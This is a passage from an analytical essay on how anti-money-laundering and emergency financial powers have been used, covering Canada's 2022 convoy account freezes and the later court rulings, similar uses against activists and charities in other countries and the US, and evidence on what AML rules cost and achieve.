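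The ban on giving property to participants meant the Order could apply to donors. The appeal court noted that the regulations even covered someone who brought food or water to a peaceful protester while others were blocking traffic. The police say they concentrated on organizers and people at the protests. Jacques said the Order was not retroactive, so a donation made before 15 February was not covered. The freezes were therefore much narrower than the Order allowed, but that depended on police and banks showing restraint.

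### What the freezes owed to anti-money-laundering rules

The Emergencies Act authorized the freezes. Canada's AML law did not permit them, since taking part in a protest is not money laundering.

The banks could act within days largely because they had already built identification, monitoring and reporting systems to comply with AML rules. When the RCMP sent a name, a bank could search for it much as it would for a name on a sanctions list. The Order defined some of the firms it covered by referring to Canada's main AML statute.

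The Canadian government used a separate law to give new instructions to firms that already had the necessary records. This route to mission creep differs from those in the earlier sections because Parliament did not widen the purposes of AML law and officials did not read a new purpose into it. A clause limiting AML powers to financial crime would not have prevented the freezes, because the government was not using those powers. Governments elsewhere have used financial-crime law itself against activists.

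The Order extended AML duties directly to crowdfunding platforms and some payment firms. Protesters had raised money through a crowdfunding site, mostly from donors in the United States, and the AML rules had not covered such sites. A platform or payment firm that held a designated person's property now had to register with the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), the Canadian counterpart of FinCEN. It also had to report suspicious transactions and those of C$10,000 or more. The appeal court's summary suggests that every firm had to register, but the Order's text applies this duty only to these two kinds of business.

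A transaction counted as suspicious only if it might involve money laundering or terrorist financing, so supporting the protest did not by itself make a transaction suspicious. But the Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures*, a clause-by-clause guide to the Order, says suspicious transaction reports were also meant to help police find and act against designated persons. The government had therefore extended an anti-money-laundering duty partly to help end a protest.

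The duty lapsed with the Order, and according to the guide, FINTRAC would stop getting these reports until the government changed the regulations permanently. It did so in April 2022 by extending the ordinary AML regulations to crowdfunding platforms and certain payment firms. There is a reasonable case for the extension, because a platform that collects money from strangers in several countries carries much the same risks as a money transmitter. The government could have made that case before the convoy, but the emergency gave it a reason to act quickly, as the September 11 attacks had for customer identification in the United States.

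After the Order ended, according to the Justice guide, the RCMP could keep using what firms had disclosed, although using it in unrelated investigations would require careful thought about constitutional rights. CSIS could keep what was strictly necessary to investigate threats to national security. The firms could not use information from the government for any other purpose.

### The government's defense and the Rouleau inquiry

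The government argues that it faced a fast-moving crisis and ended it with targeted, temporary measures. According to its memorandum, tow-truck drivers had refused to help remove the trucks, court injunctions had not worked, and the premier of Manitoba had asked for federal action. Freezing accounts was meant to make people leave without the police using force. In a written answer to Parliament, the RCMP said the information it gave to financial firms had encouraged many protesters in Ottawa to leave peacefully.

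This is the best argument for the freezes, because losing access to money for a week is much less serious than being injured in a police operation. But when a member of Parliament asked how many of the protest's leaders had left because of the freezes, the RCMP had no figures. The convoy lost momentum after the freezes began, but police also arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between 17 and 21 February. The freezes may have helped, but nobody has shown how much.

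The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry whenever a government uses it. Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry into the 2022 use, which reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*. He reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's high threshold and that its decision to use the Act was appropriate.

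Rouleau said that financial costs and lost trade were not enough in themselves to justify the emergency, though he did consider their effects on people's health and safety, according to Trucknews' *Emergencies Act crackdown on ‘Freedom Convoy’ was justified*. He also found that better policing and more involvement from all levels of government could have avoided the need for the Act, according to CTV News' *9 things you might have missed in the emergencies act inquiry report*.

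### Two courts disagree

Civil liberties groups and several protesters had meanwhile gone to court. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled largely in their favor. On 16 January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the government's appeal, agreeing with Mosley that declaring the emergency was unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority.

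The Act's two main conditions are a threat to the security of Canada and a national emergency that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The government based its claim of a security threat on the threat or use of serious violence for political ends. The appeal court held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that either condition was met.

Some of the evidence came from the government's own agencies. CSIS had never assessed the protests as a threat to the security of Canada in the legal sense. Shortly before the declaration, the head of the RCMP wrote in an email that the authorities had not yet exhausted their available tools. She did not get to present that view to the ministers and officials who met on 13 February to advise the prime minister. The government replies, in the Department of Justice Canada's *Qs & As*, that the decision belongs to it and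 not to CSIS. That is correct, but the government still needs reasonable grounds, which are harder to show when its own security service disagrees.

The rulings are unusual. Courts in common-law countries have tended to defer to governments on emergencies, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a legal commentary.

The appeal court also found two breaches of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of Canada's constitution. The first was of paragraph 2(b), which protects freedom of expression. The regulations made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to attend a protest where other people were blocking traffic. The judges said the government could have banned the blockades themselves, as Ontario and Nova Scotia had already done. The freezes depended on the same prohibitions, so a peaceful protester could face prosecution and lose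 access to a bank account.

### Why sharing the data was unlawful but freezing the money was not a "seizure"

The second breach was of section 8 of the Charter, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. The court considered the freezes and the information sharing separately.

On appeal, the government won on the freezes. Mosley had reasoned that most people would call losing access to their money a seizure, but the appeal judges held that section 8 protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property. They found that freezing an account was neither a search nor a seizure, because it did not by itself reveal anything about the customer or help an investigation.

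The government lost on the sharing of information. It conceded that this involved searches but argued that they were reasonable. The court rejected that argument in several steps:

1. Canadians have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their financial information.
2. A search without a warrant is presumed unreasonable, so the government had to justify it.
3. The government said it only wanted to discourage people from taking part, which would call for a less demanding test than a criminal investigation. But the information could be evidence of the new crimes, and the Order did not limit how the police could use it. The court therefore applied relatively close scrutiny.
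4. A bank needed only a "reason to believe" that a customer was a designated person. Nobody independent had to approve the disclosure beforehand, and the customer could not challenge it afterwards.
5. The method of identifying people was unreliable. The judges found the idea that banks might rely on news and social media "troubling in the extreme".

A government can still defend a breach of the Charter by showing that the measure was justified. The judges accepted that preventing violence was a pressing aim, but thought the government could have pursued it in several less intrusive ways. The Order could have barred police from using the data in prosecutions without a court's permission, required stronger grounds for suspicion, or let customers contest their designation.

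An American customer would probably have lost at the first step because of the third-party doctrine. The Canadian judges also wrote that the Order had "effectively deputized" the banks to act as agents of the RCMP. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about American banks in *Shultz*.

The ruling still gives little protection to people whose main complaint is that they could not pay the rent. The freezes were unlawful because the government had no valid emergency, and a future government with a valid one could freeze accounts again without breaching section 8. Saskatchewan's attorney general argued that the freezes also violated the right to due process in the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older federal statute. The court did not decide the point because Saskatchewan, as an intervener, could not raise new issues, and the two protesters in the case whose accounts had been frozen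 had not made the argument on appeal.

### Nine days to release, four years to a ruling

| Event | Date | Time since the Order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Order takes effect | 15 February 2022 | |
| All accounts are available again | 24 February 2022 | 9 days |
| The Rouleau inquiry reports | 17 February 2023 | 1 year |
| The Federal Court rules | 29 January 2024 | Almost 2 years |
| The Federal Court of Appeal rules | 16 January 2026 | 3 years and 11 months |
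| The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 22 October 2026 | 4 years and 8 months |

Kristen Nagle, a nurse, filed the first challenge two days after the Order took effect. Her motion to suspend the measures came before the court on 25 February, after the government had revoked them. Her account had never been frozen, and the courts later dismissed her case because the measures had not affected her directly enough. The government also asked the Federal Court to dismiss all the cases because the measures had ended. Mosley refused, partly because a government could otherwise do the same again without any guidance from the courts.

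A brief freeze is hard to stop in court because it can end before a judge hears the case. After that, the most a court can do in this kind of case is declare the freeze illegal. Such a ruling matters more for the next emergency, because ministers and their lawyers now have to expect a similar one. The customer also can't sue the bank for complying.

Political checks worked faster than the courts. The House of Commons had to vote on the emergency within days, the government ended it after nine, and the inquiry began automatically. This compares well with the United States, where FinCEN has kept renewing its "temporary" cash-reporting orders. The freezing of protesters' accounts, the most severe measure, ended completely, but the much milder AML duties for crowdfunding platforms became permanent.

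The Supreme Court of Canada may still change the law. The government says the lower courts judged its decision with hindsight and wrongly applied criminal-law standards to the sharing of information. The Court has also allowed two civil liberties groups to cross-appeal. According to the docket in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, written arguments are due between February and May 2027 and the Court has not set a hearing date, so a final ruling is unlikely until more than five years after the freezes.

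## Financial-crime powers used against activists and charities in the United States and other countries

Canada's government needed an emergency law to freeze protesters' accounts, but other governments have used financial-crime law against their critics. Some tightened the rules for charities, some froze accounts they suspected of holding criminal or terrorist money, and Russia opened a laundering case against an opposition group. In the United States, the disputed cases mostly concern searches of bank data, and the targets include people on both the right and the left.

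### Charity law and Recommendation 8

FATF wrote what is now Recommendation 8 in October 2001, when officials feared that terrorists were raising money through charities. FATF told countries to review their laws on nonprofit organizations, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to abuse. It did not distinguish between high-risk groups, such as a relief group sending cash into a war zone, and low-risk ones, such as a local choir. A government that wanted more control over associations in general could therefore present that control as an international obligation.

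In 2016, FATF dropped its claim about the vulnerability of nonprofits and told countries to concentrate on those actually at risk. Even so, in December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey's parliament passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend an association's officials while they faced prosecution for terrorism offenses. Turkish prosecutors often bring such charges against journalists and human rights lawyers. Its title refers to financing weapons of mass destruction, but much of the law concerned associations. FATF still put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021, and urged it to make sure that its supervision did not discourage legitimate nonprofit work.

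In July 2020, Serbia's financial intelligence agency used its existing powers to ask banks for data on more than 50 organizations and individuals, including investigative journalists. Officials called the request routine.

In 2021 FATF acknowledged that its standards had unintended consequences, including account closures, financial exclusion, and "undue targeting" of nonprofits through misuse of the standards. It revised Recommendation 8 again in 2023 to require focused and proportionate measures. The correction was substantive, but it came 22 years after the original text, and FATF cannot repeal the charity laws that countries passed in the meantime.

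### Account freezes in Nigeria and Hong Kong

In October 2020 young Nigerians protested against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a police unit known for extortion and killings, under the slogan #EndSARS. Some organizers soon lost access to their bank accounts. The Central Bank of Nigeria then asked a federal court to freeze the accounts of 20 people and organizations for 90 days, saying their transactions might involve terrorist financing. The judge granted the order on 4 November after hearing only the central bank's side. He lifted it in February 2021, after the central bank and the account holders agreed to end the case.

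Unlike the Canadian freeze, the Nigerian one had a judge's approval, yet it lasted about ten times as long. A court order does little to protect customers if the judge hears from them only after the money is frozen.

Hong Kong's police can stop payments without going to a judge. A bank that suspects an account holds criminal proceeds must report it, and it risks prosecution if it then releases the money without police consent. The police can refuse by issuing what lawyers call a letter of no consent. A suspicious transaction report can therefore lead directly to a freeze, whereas in the United States a report does not by itself stop the customer from using the money.

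In December 2019 Hong Kong police arrested four people connected with Spark Alliance, a fund that helped arrested protesters, and froze about HK$70 million on suspicion of money laundering. Police said some of the money had gone into personal insurance products, which would be a good reason to investigate any charity. The fund accused the police of smearing it. In an unrelated case about suspected share manipulation, a Hong Kong judge ruled in 2021 that letters of no consent, which police send to banks to freeze suspicious accounts, were unlawful, but the city's highest court upheld the system in April 2024.

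### The laundering case against Navalny's foundation

Russian investigators opened a money-laundering case against the Anti-Corruption Foundation in August 2019, during large protests over a Moscow city election. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny had founded the group to publish investigations of officials' wealth. The investigators alleged that its staff had knowingly received about a billion rubles in criminal proceeds. Courts froze accounts, and in September the police searched homes and offices in dozens of cities. The foundation said its money came from supporters' donations.

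The case disrupted the foundation long before any court had to decide whether the money came from crime. A Moscow court eventually outlawed the group under a different law, declaring it extremist in June 2021, and Russia has since prosecuted people for donating to it.

A rule that limited these powers to financial crime would not have helped in Nigeria or Russia, because the authorities there claimed to be pursuing financial crime. Such a limit works only if someone independent checks the claim early. Section 314(a) has this limit, but no judge checks the investigator's claim before the search.

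### Bank data after January 6

Michel (2024), of the Cato Institute, told a House subcommittee that after the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, federal investigators asked financial firms to search customers' transactions for terms such as "MAGA", "Trump" and "Bass Pro Shops". Michel also said that the Treasury's FinCEN had shared material that listed travel with no apparent purpose and purchases of extremist books, including religious texts, as possible signs of extremism.

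According to Michel, Bank of America also appears to have voluntarily given the FBI, without a subpoena, a list of people who used its cards in the Washington area between 5 and 7 January. Michel, a critic of the BSA, took these claims from a Fox News report on the House Judiciary Committee's findings. The committee's Republican majority set out its full case in two staff reports in March and December 2024, which accused the government of using banks to spy on Americans.

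Democrats on the subcommittee defended the investigators' work as a normal response to an attack on Congress. Bank of America said it had followed the law and pointed out that its dealings with the agencies took place under the first Trump administration. The timing weakens the idea that a Democratic administration was targeting its opponents, though it doesn't change how broad the searches were.

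Whether the search terms were reasonable depends on how banks used them. Searching for payments marked "MAGA" might help to show who had traveled together if banks checked only people whom the police had already placed inside the Capitol, but a search of every customer's payments would mostly find people who had voted for Trump.

The Bank of America list is harder to defend because it would have included anyone who used one of the bank's cards in Washington that week, even to buy lunch. The Right to Financial Privacy Act lets a bank tell the authorities about a possible crime, but being in Washington was not a crime. According to the committee's majority, an FBI official later had the list removed from the bureau's systems because it contained no allegation of criminal conduct.

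### What NSPM-7 asks of the Treasury

President Trump condemned these searches in his fair banking order of August 2025, partly because no specific evidence had tied the customers to a crime. Seven weeks later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directed the Treasury to look for the funders of left-wing violence.

The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025) opens by citing attacks, including the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas the day before the document was issued. It calls for the Treasury to trace the money behind domestic terrorism and political violence, and to give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports about it. The IRS must make sure that no tax-exempt group finances such violence, directly or indirectly, and refer offenders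 to the Justice Department.

The memorandum gives no agency new legal powers, but it describes the threat very broadly. It lists anti-capitalism, "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility to traditional views of the family among the "common threads" of the violence. It also directs the Attorney General to include politically motivated trespass and civil disorder among the domestic terrorism priorities.

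Suppose a bank analyst sees that a customer has given $400 to a group that organizes sit-ins. The donation is legal, but banks have good reason to file a suspicious activity report when in doubt, so guidance based on this description would probably lead them to report many lawful donors.

By October 2025, FinCEN was encouraging banks to report suspected domestic terrorism, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Trump Admin Tells Banks to Report ‘Domestic Terrorist Activity’* (Kaminsky, 2025). Treasury Secretary Bessent described the general policy publicly in July 2026. He said in *Secretary Bessent Delivers Remarks Before the Ministerial on the Resurgence of Political* that the Treasury was turning some of the tools it had used against terrorists abroad on the threat at home, and called this "the natural evolution of our mission".

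Bessent argued that violent networks hide money behind legitimate charities, and said the Treasury had already sanctioned 17 groups that it describes as sham charities financing Hamas. He also promised that the Treasury would act on suspected unlawful conduct, not beliefs, according to Zee News' *US to tighten terror finance crackdown; FATF role in focus*. That is the right standard, but outsiders can check whether the Treasury follows it only if they learn what conduct it suspected.

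### The unions in the Minnesota case

A criminal case in Minneapolis best shows how NSPM-7 works in practice. Starting in late 2025, the Department of Homeland Security sent about 3,000 officers to the city for roughly three months to enforce immigration law. They made thousands of arrests, and federal officers shot and killed two US citizens during the operation. In June 2026 prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiring to impede the officers by acts ranging from throwing chunks of ice to setting up blockades, according to CBS News' *Federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups and unions, documents show*. All 15 have pleaded not guilty, according to FOX 9's *Undercover DHS agents surveilled activists, labor unions during Operation Metro Surge*.

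Prosecutors had to give the defense documents from the investigation, and the defense lawyer Kevin Riach put many of them on the public record. The documents describe Operation Puppet Master, run by Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the department's investigative arm. Its stated target was a network that supported "violent opportunists and agitators". According to the defense filing described in Talking Points Memo's *DHS Spied on Churches, Libraries and Union Halls in Minneapolis Protest Crackdown*, agents cited NSPM-7 as their authority to open the operation.

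Prosecutors showed the grand jury a Homeland Security Investigations slide titled "The Conspiracy" with 18 organizations on it, from a bicycle repair collective to the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions. None of the groups under investigation has faced criminal charges, according to *DHS Spied on Labor Unions During Anti-ICE Protests in Minnesota* in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine whose staff belong to one of the unions.

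The financial side of the investigation included section 314(a) requests. Talking Points Memo's *DHS Brings PATRIOT Act Tool to Bear in NSPM-7 Investigation* first reported on 2 September 2026 that agents' emails showed such a request, but could not determine whom it concerned. Later reporting partly answered that question.

| Claim | Support for it |
| --- | --- |
| HSI made a section 314(a) request about the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) | Court filings, according to NPR |
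| HSI made a similar request about the Communications Workers of America (CWA) | Riach, who says other documents indicate it |
| The government obtained years of certain financial records for both unions and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group | Government documents, according to CBS News |
| Agents had no evidence of a crime that would justify obtaining the records | Riach's allegation |
| The unions financed terrorism or laundered money | No public evidence |

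Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) seems to have used the request as the usual first step before demanding records. The government sought three years of wire transfers by the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) in an inquiry into "domestic terrorist financing", according to The New Republic. In another document, the department asked the operators of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transferring money, to keep a summons secret indefinitely.

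For any such request, HSI had to certify that it had credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. FinCEN did not answer when NPR asked what suspected crime the two requests cited, and the immigration agency declined to discuss a case in litigation. HSI may have evidence that it has not disclosed, such as payments from a union account to someone who assaulted an officer. But a union's support for a protest where other people break the law is not terrorist financing. By the fair banking order's standard, the government should be able to point to specific evidence about the unions.

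### Accounts closed without an order

A bank can also close an account without any official asking it to. Banks sometimes drop whole countries or types of customer, a practice known as de-risking, because serving them costs too much or risks a penalty. *Fixing AML* (Woodsome and Ramachandran, 2018) cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 28 percent of money transfer companies said they had lost access to traditional financial services, and a quarter of those had found no alternative. Aid groups have the same problem because they send money to places such as Syria and Yemen, where banks see the most risk.

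AML rules are only part of the reason banks close accounts. Woodsome and Ramachandran note that small countries may generate too few payments to cover a bank's costs, which would be true to some extent even with lighter rules. Such a closure can hurt a charity as much as a freeze, but the charity has no government decision to challenge in court.

Officials can also encourage account closures without ordering them. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department subpoenaed banks and payment processors that handled money for businesses suspected of fraud. Separately, the FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, including payday lenders and sellers of firearms and ammunition. Owners of lawful businesses said that their banks dropped them as a result. The Justice Department's ethics office found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted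 lawful lenders, but a cautious bank could still have closed accounts to avoid scrutiny. The department ended the operation in 2017.

The fair banking order addresses this kind of pressure by telling regulators to stop criticizing banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to look for past account closures based on politics or religion. The regulators' September 2026 statement on what banks may tell customers, which cites the order, does not address money transmitters, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* (2026), so it offers no clear benefit to people who send money through them.

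The administration has not applied the principle to everyone. In July 2026 Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, said NSPM-7 would let the government "defund, de-bank, arrest, prosecute" political terrorists, according to Common Dreams, a progressive outlet. His remark is compatible with the order if the government debanks only actual terrorists, but banks usually have to decide whether to keep a customer long before a court has ruled on whether that customer is a terrorist.

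### How common political uses are

No public evidence suggests that a large share of section 314(a) requests or suspicious activity reports involves politics. Agencies made just under 1,400 section 314(a) requests in fiscal 2026, so the two alleged requests about unions would be about one in 700. Financial institutions file almost five million suspicious activity reports a year, mostly about fraud, unexplained cash and similar matters.

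These figures count only the cases that came to light, and both American disputes came to light in unusual ways. The Minnesota documents became public because prosecutors charged people, who then had a right to see the evidence. The January 6 material became public because the House majority wanted to expose it and had subpoena power. People whom agents search for but never charge would normally not find out, because the requests and reports are secret.

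FinCEN's published totals do not show how many requests or reports concerned political activity. If 1 percent of suspicious activity reports concerned lawful political activity, that would be about 48,000 reports a year, and readers could not tell from the totals.

An inspector general could get a much better estimate by reading a random sample of requests and the evidence behind them. If a sample of 300 included no political requests, the true share would probably be below 1 percent. At the current rate of requests, that could still mean up to 14 political ones a year, and a single request can cover a union with nearly two million members.

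## Measured results and the reasons the system keeps growing

The government also has little idea how well the rules do their main job, which is to make crime less profitable. The usual measure is the interception rate, the share of criminal proceeds that authorities recover. Published estimates of the worldwide rate are about 0.1 or 0.2 percent.

### Where the 0.2 percent comes from

The best-known estimate of the share of laundered money that governments seize is 0.2 percent. It comes from Pietschmann and Walker (2011), *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). They divided the $3.1 billion that 38 countries had seized in connection with money laundering, in 2010 or the latest year with data, by $1.6 trillion, their estimate of the money laundered worldwide in 2009.

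The $1.6 trillion estimate pools earlier studies that used different methods and definitions of crime. It is also smaller than the total proceeds of crime, which those studies put at $2.1 trillion. The table shows the same $3.1 billion divided by several of their estimates.

| What counts as criminal money | Estimate for 2009 | Share seized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laundered proceeds of transnational organized crime | $580 billion | 0.53% |
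| All proceeds of transnational organized crime | $870 billion | 0.36% |
| All laundered money | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| All proceeds of crime | $2.1 trillion | 0.15% |
| All proceeds of crime, high end of the range | $3.2 trillion | 0.10% |

The rate changes fivefold even though the amount seized stays the same. The $3.1 billion figure is doubtful too, because it covers only 38 of the 62 countries in the analysis and more than 80 percent of it came from North America. It may also include money that police found without help from a bank.

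Ronald Pol, a New Zealand political scientist, reached a lower rate in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). He compared about $3 billion in recovered money with $3 trillion in criminal income, a rate of 0.1 percent, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. His recovery figure is almost the same as UNODC's, so his rate is lower because his guess at criminal income is larger, and it is little evidence of whether enforcement got worse. Pol calls the data "poorly validated" and says his findings cannot be definitive.

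Newer estimates of criminal income may contain less new information than they seem to. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite an anti-crime coalition's figures of $3.6 trillion in criminal proceeds, of which $2.7 trillion is laundered. These are 3.6 and 2.7 percent of world GDP, the same percentages UNODC published for 2009. The newer figures appear to be the old percentages applied to a larger world economy.

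The critics' main claim still holds, because criminals keep nearly all their money under any of these assumptions. Even if real seizures were twice UNODC's estimate and only organized crime were counted, the seizure rate would be about 1 percent. Pol also found a rate of about 1 percent for New Zealand, according to RNZ's *Anti-money laundering rules ineffective, says study* (2018).

The interception rate doesn't measure deterrence, so a low rate doesn't show that the rules have almost no effect. Suppose criminals in one country earn $1 billion a year and the police recover $2 million. New bank rules then discourage half of the crime, so criminals earn $500 million and the police recover $1 million. The rate is 0.2 percent both before and after the rules.

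### What the rules cost, and who is counting

Most estimates of the total cost come from people who have a reason to favor a high figure. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) says financial institutions spent an estimated $206 billion worldwide in 2023. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, published a survey that year with the same total. Pol, who thinks the policy has failed, puts the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion.

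Anthony, who wants Congress to repeal the Bank Secrecy Act, puts the U.S. cost at $59 billion a year. He thinks this is too low because it leaves out the business that banks lose when they drop customers who are expensive to check. His testimony doesn't say who made the estimate or what it includes.

GAO, which has less reason to exaggerate, examined the costs of 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 percent at the three largest. American banks spend roughly $600 billion a year on everything except interest, so if GAO's percentages held for all of them, they would spend at most about $12 billion complying with these rules. But 11 banks are a small sample, the country's largest banks may spend proportionally more, and the $59 billion presumably covers other financial firms as well. The true figure could be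 anywhere between $12 billion and $59 billion, so calculations that start from $59 billion deserve little weight.

Pol finds that the rules cost more than a hundred times the money they recover. This ratio is not a fair test of the rules, because raising money is not their only purpose.

### What investigators get

Anthony compares his $59 billion figure with 28.7 million reports and just 275 investigations. The 275 includes only cases that a BSA report started at the IRS's criminal division. It excludes cases at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and every state and local police force.

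They also leave out cases in which a report helped after the investigation had begun. If the 275 are the 11.7 percent of the division's investigations that FinCEN counted as beginning with a report in fiscal 2025, the division opened about 2,350 investigations, and about 2,080 of them had a report on the main subject. Reports probably helped in more than 275 cases but fewer than 2,080, since a suspect who runs a cash business will often have a report on file that contains nothing new to investigators.

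For its 2020 study, GAO also surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that over 72 percent had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand a case. The survey is stronger evidence than FinCEN's own user surveys, though it still relies on what investigators remember and choose to say.

Independent academics largely accept this part of the defense. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the American system expensive and a possible threat to civil liberties, but also say it plays a pivotal role in law enforcement. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the most thorough recent review, finds evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), the American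 studies that Nazzari and Reuter summarize show that reports have corroborated evidence against drug traffickers and human smugglers.

Nazzari and Reuter, however, find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Price is a good test because launderers who face more risk and work should charge drug dealers more. Almost two decades earlier, Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, found only anecdotes about how controls affected laundering methods and prices.

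One of the better causal studies, by Sergey Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams, looks at Colombia, which tightened its rules for banks in 2008. Deposits then fell in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that some traffickers took their money out of banks or stopped putting it in. The study does not show that they sold fewer drugs. Banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere, and small firms in places with little trafficking lost sales and jobs.

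The rules probably help investigators and make banks less convenient for criminals, but the available studies can't establish whether the rules reduce crime enough to justify their cost.

### Why nobody has settled it

The effects of these rules are hard to measure partly because successful laundering is hidden. But governments could have learned much more than they have by introducing a rule in some regions before others, or by recording which reports led to convictions.

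Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter studied how international bodies assess countries' AML systems. They found that the assessments had little in common with what social scientists call evaluation, which measures how well a policy achieves its goals. Assessors mostly checked whether a country had the right laws and institutions. The task force added a test of "effectiveness" in 2014, but Pol argues in The Conversation that the test still measures activity, such as the number of laundering prosecutions, which can rise without any drop in crime.

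The same problem affects banks. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The Justice Department said the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions. Yet the bank's anti-money-laundering program had looked adequate on paper, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

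Congress tried to get better data through the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which requires the government to report how often BSA reports lead to investigations, arrests and convictions. FinCEN's acting director told a House committee in 2022 that detailed reports would be ready by the end of that year. According to Anthony, the reports had still not appeared in May 2026. He blames FinCEN, but the Justice Department has to supply the figures, and one congressman sent his complaint there.

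### Who pays and who gets the blame

The system kept growing for half a century despite uncertain results, partly because its cost hardly appears in the government's budget. FinCEN spends about $190 million a year, while covered businesses spend billions. When officials add a question to a form, banks pay to ask it, and Congress doesn't have to raise a tax or cut another program. Banks eventually pass the burden to customers through higher fees or closed accounts, but few customers can see the connection. In a Cato Institute survey, 83 percent of respondents said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records. Cato has an interest in that answer, but even if the true figure is well below 83 percent, a majority has had little influence because the issue decides few votes.

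The ownership register fits this explanation well, because business owners had to do the paperwork themselves, and the government abandoned most of the register within five years.

Officials also have more to fear from a missing report than from a useless one. After an attack or a scandal, reporters and legislators ask who missed the warning, but seldom who collected millions of reports that nobody read. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress made a previously rejected customer identification rule law. The lack of statistics on whether reports are useful has led only to some letters and hearings. FinCEN has likewise kept renewing the border cash orders without figures on how many criminals they helped catch.

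This seems to be the best-supported explanation, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. An official who doesn't know whether a report will stop an attack has good reason to keep collecting such reports when someone else bears the cost.

### Do large banks and vendors want complexity?

A more cynical theory is that large banks like complicated rules because small rivals can't afford them. GAO's figures show that compliance takes a larger share of expenses at small banks than at large ones. In a master's thesis, Looney (2012) argues that private firms use compliance requirements to strengthen their position and keep smaller firms out. The Global Anticorruption Blog raises the same possibility, but only as a question.

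Most of the evidence suggests that large banks did not push for the rules. Banks opposed the customer rule in 1998, and their trade groups now support higher reporting thresholds. Regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank for laundering violations, often billions of dollars. But the studies that Nazzari and Reuter reviewed found that such fines tend to raise a bank's share price, if they affect it at all. Large banks can therefore tolerate the rules and may benefit from them in some ways, but that doesn't mean they caused them.

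Compliance vendors have a simpler interest, since each new duty gives them something to sell. They also supply many of the figures in the debate. Nasdaq, whose subsidiary Verafin sells software for detecting financial crime, produced a widely quoted estimate of $3.1 trillion in illicit funds. A large estimate helps sell software and may also help officials argue for more powers, but nobody seems to have traced a particular rule to vendors' lobbying.

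### Small states under pressure

Countries with few launderers and even fewer investigators adopted the same expensive system. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues that developing countries mostly did so under outside pressure, or to look respectable to investors, rather than because they had seen it work elsewhere. The threat of an FATF listing makes adoption rational for a government even if the rules do nothing about crime at home.

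A field experiment that Sharman ran with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson supports his account. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails requesting shell companies from firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard much more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, which had pressed the havens to adopt it.

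The result suggests that countries don't adopt the rules in proportion to their laundering problem. But outside pressure explains only how the system spread, not why the United States, which no listing could seriously hurt, kept adding rules at home.

### Weak results as an argument for wider rules

Anti-money-laundering controls recover 0.2 percent of the criminal money they target, a rate that would put a policy in trouble in most fields. Pietschmann and Walker compared that rate with drug seizures, which take more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, and asked whether something was wrong with the control system. They concluded that the international rules were adequate but that some countries were failing to carry them out. They wrote that the system would work only if it had no loopholes.

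Critics can reach similar conclusions. Nazzari and Reuter attribute the failure partly to the countries that promoted the system, which left out important parts of it at home. The United States, for example, has not fully covered lawyers and real estate professionals.

They could be right. Depositors affected by a treaty moved their money to havens without one, so partial coverage may achieve much less than full coverage. But they can make this argument whatever the results are. They can take rising seizures as proof that the rules work and should be extended, and low seizures as proof that criminals are using a business the rules don't cover yet. Pol compares the outcome to a stack of colanders that governments keep adding to in the hope of holding water.

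Australia extended its rules to accountants in mid-2026, although Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* (2025) had called the evidence of the rules' impact "disturbingly weak". Before such a change, a government that believed in the loophole theory could state how much it expected launderers' fees or seizures to rise, so that a smaller rise would count against the theory.

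### Attempts to reduce reporting

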